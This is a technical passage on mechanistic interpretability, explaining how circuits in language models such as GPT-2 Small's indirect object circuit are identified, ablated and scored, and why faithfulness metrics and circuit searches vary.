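Dependence is guaranteed to carry through from a to the output if b lies on every path between them and a can give b any of its values. Mueller thinks single neurons or heads will rarely meet this condition, because information can take many paths around them. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer might meet it, but is hard to interpret. An arrow in a circuit should therefore count as a claim only about the two nodes it connects, unless an experiment has tested the longer path.

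Many search methods keep a component only if ablating it changes the final output, so they would leave out a even though b can't be explained without it. Mueller shows this effect in Pythia 70M, which continues numbered lists. Earlier work had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the published circuit included nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer, and found features that detect particular numbers in layer 0, lists of numbers in layer 1, and increasing lists in layer 2. The search also brought in less useful features, such as some that respond to numbers inside citations. Keeping every local dependence would make the circuit too large to understand, so Mueller recommends using more varied data to filter out features that matter for only a few inputs.

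### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known circuit in a language model, a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. In their example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They proposed that the circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the other.

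The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

- **Duplicate token heads** notice that "John" has appeared before.
- **Previous token heads** and **induction heads** together provide a second route to the same information.
- **S-inhibition heads** stop later heads from attending to "John", the subject.
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. There are three.
- **Negative name mover heads** push against the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge against confident mistakes.
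- **Backup name mover heads** do little in normal operation but copy the name when someone ablates the regular name movers. There are eight.

Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour as the difference between the logits of the two names. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The average difference in the intact model was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". They ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. When they ablated everything outside the circuit this way, 87 per cent of the difference remained.

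That was a strong result for 2022, and it supports sufficiency. Wang and colleagues also asked whether the circuit was complete, meaning that it included every component the model uses for the task, and whether it was minimal. They reported that the circuit failed their most challenging tests.

### Backups and counterweights

The backup heads are the clearest case of redundancy in this circuit. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference on their prompts by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. So the three name movers are not necessary for the behaviour, even though they normally do most of the copying.

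Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method therefore measures each candidate u twice, once with the main components S in place and once without them. In terms of s, the quantity of interest is

$$\big[s(N \setminus S) - s(N \setminus (S \cup u))\big] - \big[s(N) - s(N \setminus u)\big]$$

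although they actually use the size of the change in the whole output distribution. In the max network, with h₁ as S and h₂ as u, this is (1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1. For an irrelevant neuron it is 0.

Ranking GPT-2's heads this way placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the best method that used only the intact model reached 67 per cent. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40 per cent, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular name movers.

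They also removed the name movers while freezing the heads they had found at their values from the intact model, and the logit difference now fell sharply. This is the same kind of experiment as holding Billy's rock in the air. It supports calling the name movers an actual cause on these prompts, although ordinary ablation makes them look unimportant.

Other models also compensate for ablated components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is ablated, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the model compensates imperfectly for the loss of many heads in later layers.

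Researchers disagree about what is happening in these cases. Suppose a component c adds 10 to the right answer's lead, and a later component r always subtracts 60 per cent of whatever c adds, so the lead is 4. If we ablate c, the lead falls by only 4, although c was contributing 10, because r has nothing to subtract. This looks like repair, even though no component switched on to make up the other 6.

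Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works like this. Instead of removing a signal outright, they turn it down gradually. A dose λ of 1 is the intact model, 0 removes the signal, and −1 replaces it with the opposite signal. They claim that the contribution of a later unit r is

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

with a fixed slope γ_r. A unit with a negative slope is a *counterweight*. If r were a backup with a switch, the graph should instead be flat and then bend.

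They tested four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

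This account is partly compatible with dormant backups. If r contributes 0.5 − 0.5λ, it contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone, so it looks like a dormant backup even though it has no switch. We can also conclude less from the 52 counterweights because Ahmad and colleagues picked units that write words for truth or falsity.

Compensation can also come from other components contributing more, as well as from weaker opposition. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two effects. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, increased contributions made up 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more ablated, they were at least twice as large as the effect of weaker opposition.

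Whether a backup belongs in the circuit depends on what the explanation is for, as with the adder's duplicate copy of x + y. One circuit's measured incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24 when the heads that Gong and colleagues found were added to it.

### How the score depends on the test

The 87 per cent for the indirect object circuit is a score for one circuit under one procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

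- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the normal signal or restore it in a run on an altered prompt
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The choice between nodes and edges is easy to overlook. Suppose head A sends its output to B and C, all three heads are in the circuit, and the circuit includes the edge from A to B but not the edge from A to C. A node-level test leaves A's output intact for both, so information still flows along an edge that the circuit excludes. An edge-level test gives C a replacement for A's output while B receives the real one. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by its nodes. Miller and colleagues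 tested it both ways and varied several other details:

| Change in procedure | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from single sentences instead of means | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the means | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the indirect object second | Higher |
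| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The median was well over 100 per cent with edges and the specified token positions, which match the original hypothesis best. This means the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than the whole model's does. Since the circuit is supposed to behave like the model, a score above 100 per cent isn't evidence of an especially good explanation.

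The last row matters because averaging the logit differences before dividing can give a different score from averaging each prompt's percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit recovers 89 per cent. The percentages for the individual prompts are 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so errors can cancel in the average, as they can in causal scrubbing.

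Miller and colleagues show that the right circuit depends on the ablation, so a better procedure would not reveal a circuit's one true score. They studied a small network whose weights a compiler had produced from a known program. One edge in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input leaves the information intact, so the circuit can omit it. Both results are correct, because the two ablations test different things. Similarly, a circuit for the indirect object task may or may not have to include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, depending on the ablation.

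### Comparing a circuit with chance

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns sufficiency, necessity and minimality into statistical tests. Let $s_x$ be the score on a single input $x$.

**Equivalence** requires that the circuit and the model outscore each other about equally often:

$$\Big|\,P\big(s_x(C) > s_x(N)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big| < 0.1$$

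This test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores slightly higher on 70 per cent of inputs fails, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest passes.

**Independence** requires that, after we ablate the circuit, the remaining model's score contains no information about the intact model's score on the same input. This is a strict form of necessity, because even a small amount of relevant information outside the circuit can make the test fail.

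**Minimality** looks at how much the circuit's score changes when we remove an edge e,

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s_x(C) - s_x(C \setminus e)\,\big|$$

Shi and colleagues decide what counts as a negligible change by adding a random path to the circuit and removing one of the new edges. They count an edge of the original circuit as unnecessary if there is significant evidence that removing it causes a larger change than removing the added edge in fewer than 90 per cent of comparisons.

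| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled networks with known circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects, in GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |

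A pass means only that the data gave no significant evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the first two tests miss a real defect.

Removing about 20 per cent of the edges from the indirect object circuit, or about half of the edges from the circuit for the years task, had little effect on the circuit's faithfulness. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges.

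The necessity results were less clear. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained transformers did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for both GPT-2 circuits, replacing all of the model's activations with those from a similar prompt with key words changed did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This did not happen with zero ablation. This is probably because replacing every activation makes the model process the altered prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations mixes the two prompts. Ablating everything therefore doesn't produce the lowest possible score, so "as bad as removing everything" is a poor standard for necessity.

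### Finding the same circuit twice

Researchers now usually find circuits by automated search, which assigns each edge an importance and keeps those above a threshold. To compare search methods without depending on one threshold, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it. With $C_k$ for the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, *MIB* uses two scores:

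$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task well, while CMD gets worse with any difference from the model. If f is 1.5 for half the circuit sizes and 0.5 for the rest, CPR is 1, the same as for a circuit that always matches the model, but CMD is 0.5 instead of 0. Leaving out the negative name movers could raise CPR and worsen CMD, so the two scores correspond to different claims. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses the same scores. To compare circuits made of different units, it counts a node as all its outgoing edges and a neuron as a fraction of that.

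Repeating a search can also give a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that in GPT-2 Small, a component's importance varies from input to input even when computed exactly. The search then averages over a limited sample and applies a threshold, which can magnify small differences. With a threshold of 0.1, an edge that averages 0.101 in one sample and 0.099 in another is in the first circuit but not the second.

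*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 would have an overlap of 80/120, or 67 per cent. A new search method produced more stable circuits than a widely used one, and they were similarly faithful. The paper also reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so some of the variation comes from the model. A circuit found on a mixture of templates may not describe what the model does on any one of them.

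One response is to look for what the searches have in common. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs a search under many settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. These frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes. The experiments used models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and short factual prompts. Redundant components can also be left out of the core. In the max network, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit might return h₁ half the time and h₂ the other half. Neither would be in the core, although the output depends only on these two.

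*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats stability as a property of the model rather than of the search, and presents evidence that it relates to how well a model generalises. If that is right, forcing a search to return one circuit for all inputs would hide information about generalisation.

### Heads and features for one behaviour

One researcher may explain a behaviour with a circuit of heads and another with a circuit of sparse features. Suppose a head's output is

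$$o = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + e$$

where d₁ and d₂ are the directions of two features, a₁ and a₂ are their activations, and e is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The claims that the head carries the name and that its first feature does are compatible, like the earlier claims about a head and a direction in its output. To test the claim about the feature, we can swap a₂ and e with their values on another prompt and leave a₁ alone. The answer should stay the same.

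A circuit of heads and a circuit of features can differ on what is necessary without contradicting each other. Suppose two heads write the same feature into the residual stream, with activations h₁ = h₂ = 1, and the output is min(1, h₁ + h₂). Removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, but removing the feature takes it to 0 because both contributions are lost. The feature is therefore necessary even though neither head is. A search over features may find a cause that a search over single heads misses.

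The two accounts conflict when they imply different results for the same experiment. Suppose the feature circuit relies on a feature that only head 5 writes, and head 5 is not in the head circuit. If the claim about the head circuit is that its heads are sufficient, the accounts can both be true, because the model may have two routes to the answer. If the claim is that ablating any other head has no effect, the accounts conflict, and ablating head 5 will show which is wrong.

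The study of numbered lists in Pythia 70M shows how a feature circuit can narrow a claim about heads. Researchers had described *successor heads*, which promote the next item in ordered lists generally. Mueller concluded that the layer-3 feature acts like a successor head but responds mainly to numbers. The two accounts make the same prediction for "1, 2, 3" but different ones for "Monday, Tuesday". More detail isn't always an advantage, since in *MIB* sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating causal variables.

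It also matters whether the two circuits explain the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name to the other one on 99.3 per cent of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) counts the same model as correct on only 79.7 per cent of prompts for the indirect object task, and uses sparse features to study the failures. Features that predict these failures could be compatible with heads that explain the preference between the two names.

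### A circuit claim in full

"This circuit causes the model to name the indirect object" leaves most of these choices open. For the original circuit and its original score, the claim of sufficiency could read as follows:

> We run GPT-2 Small on prompts from fifteen sentence templates with two single-token names. We leave the MLPs intact and replace each attention head's output at every token position where the 26-head circuit does not include that head. The replacement is the head's mean output over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. The average logit difference between the indirect object and the subject is then 87 per cent of the intact model's average.
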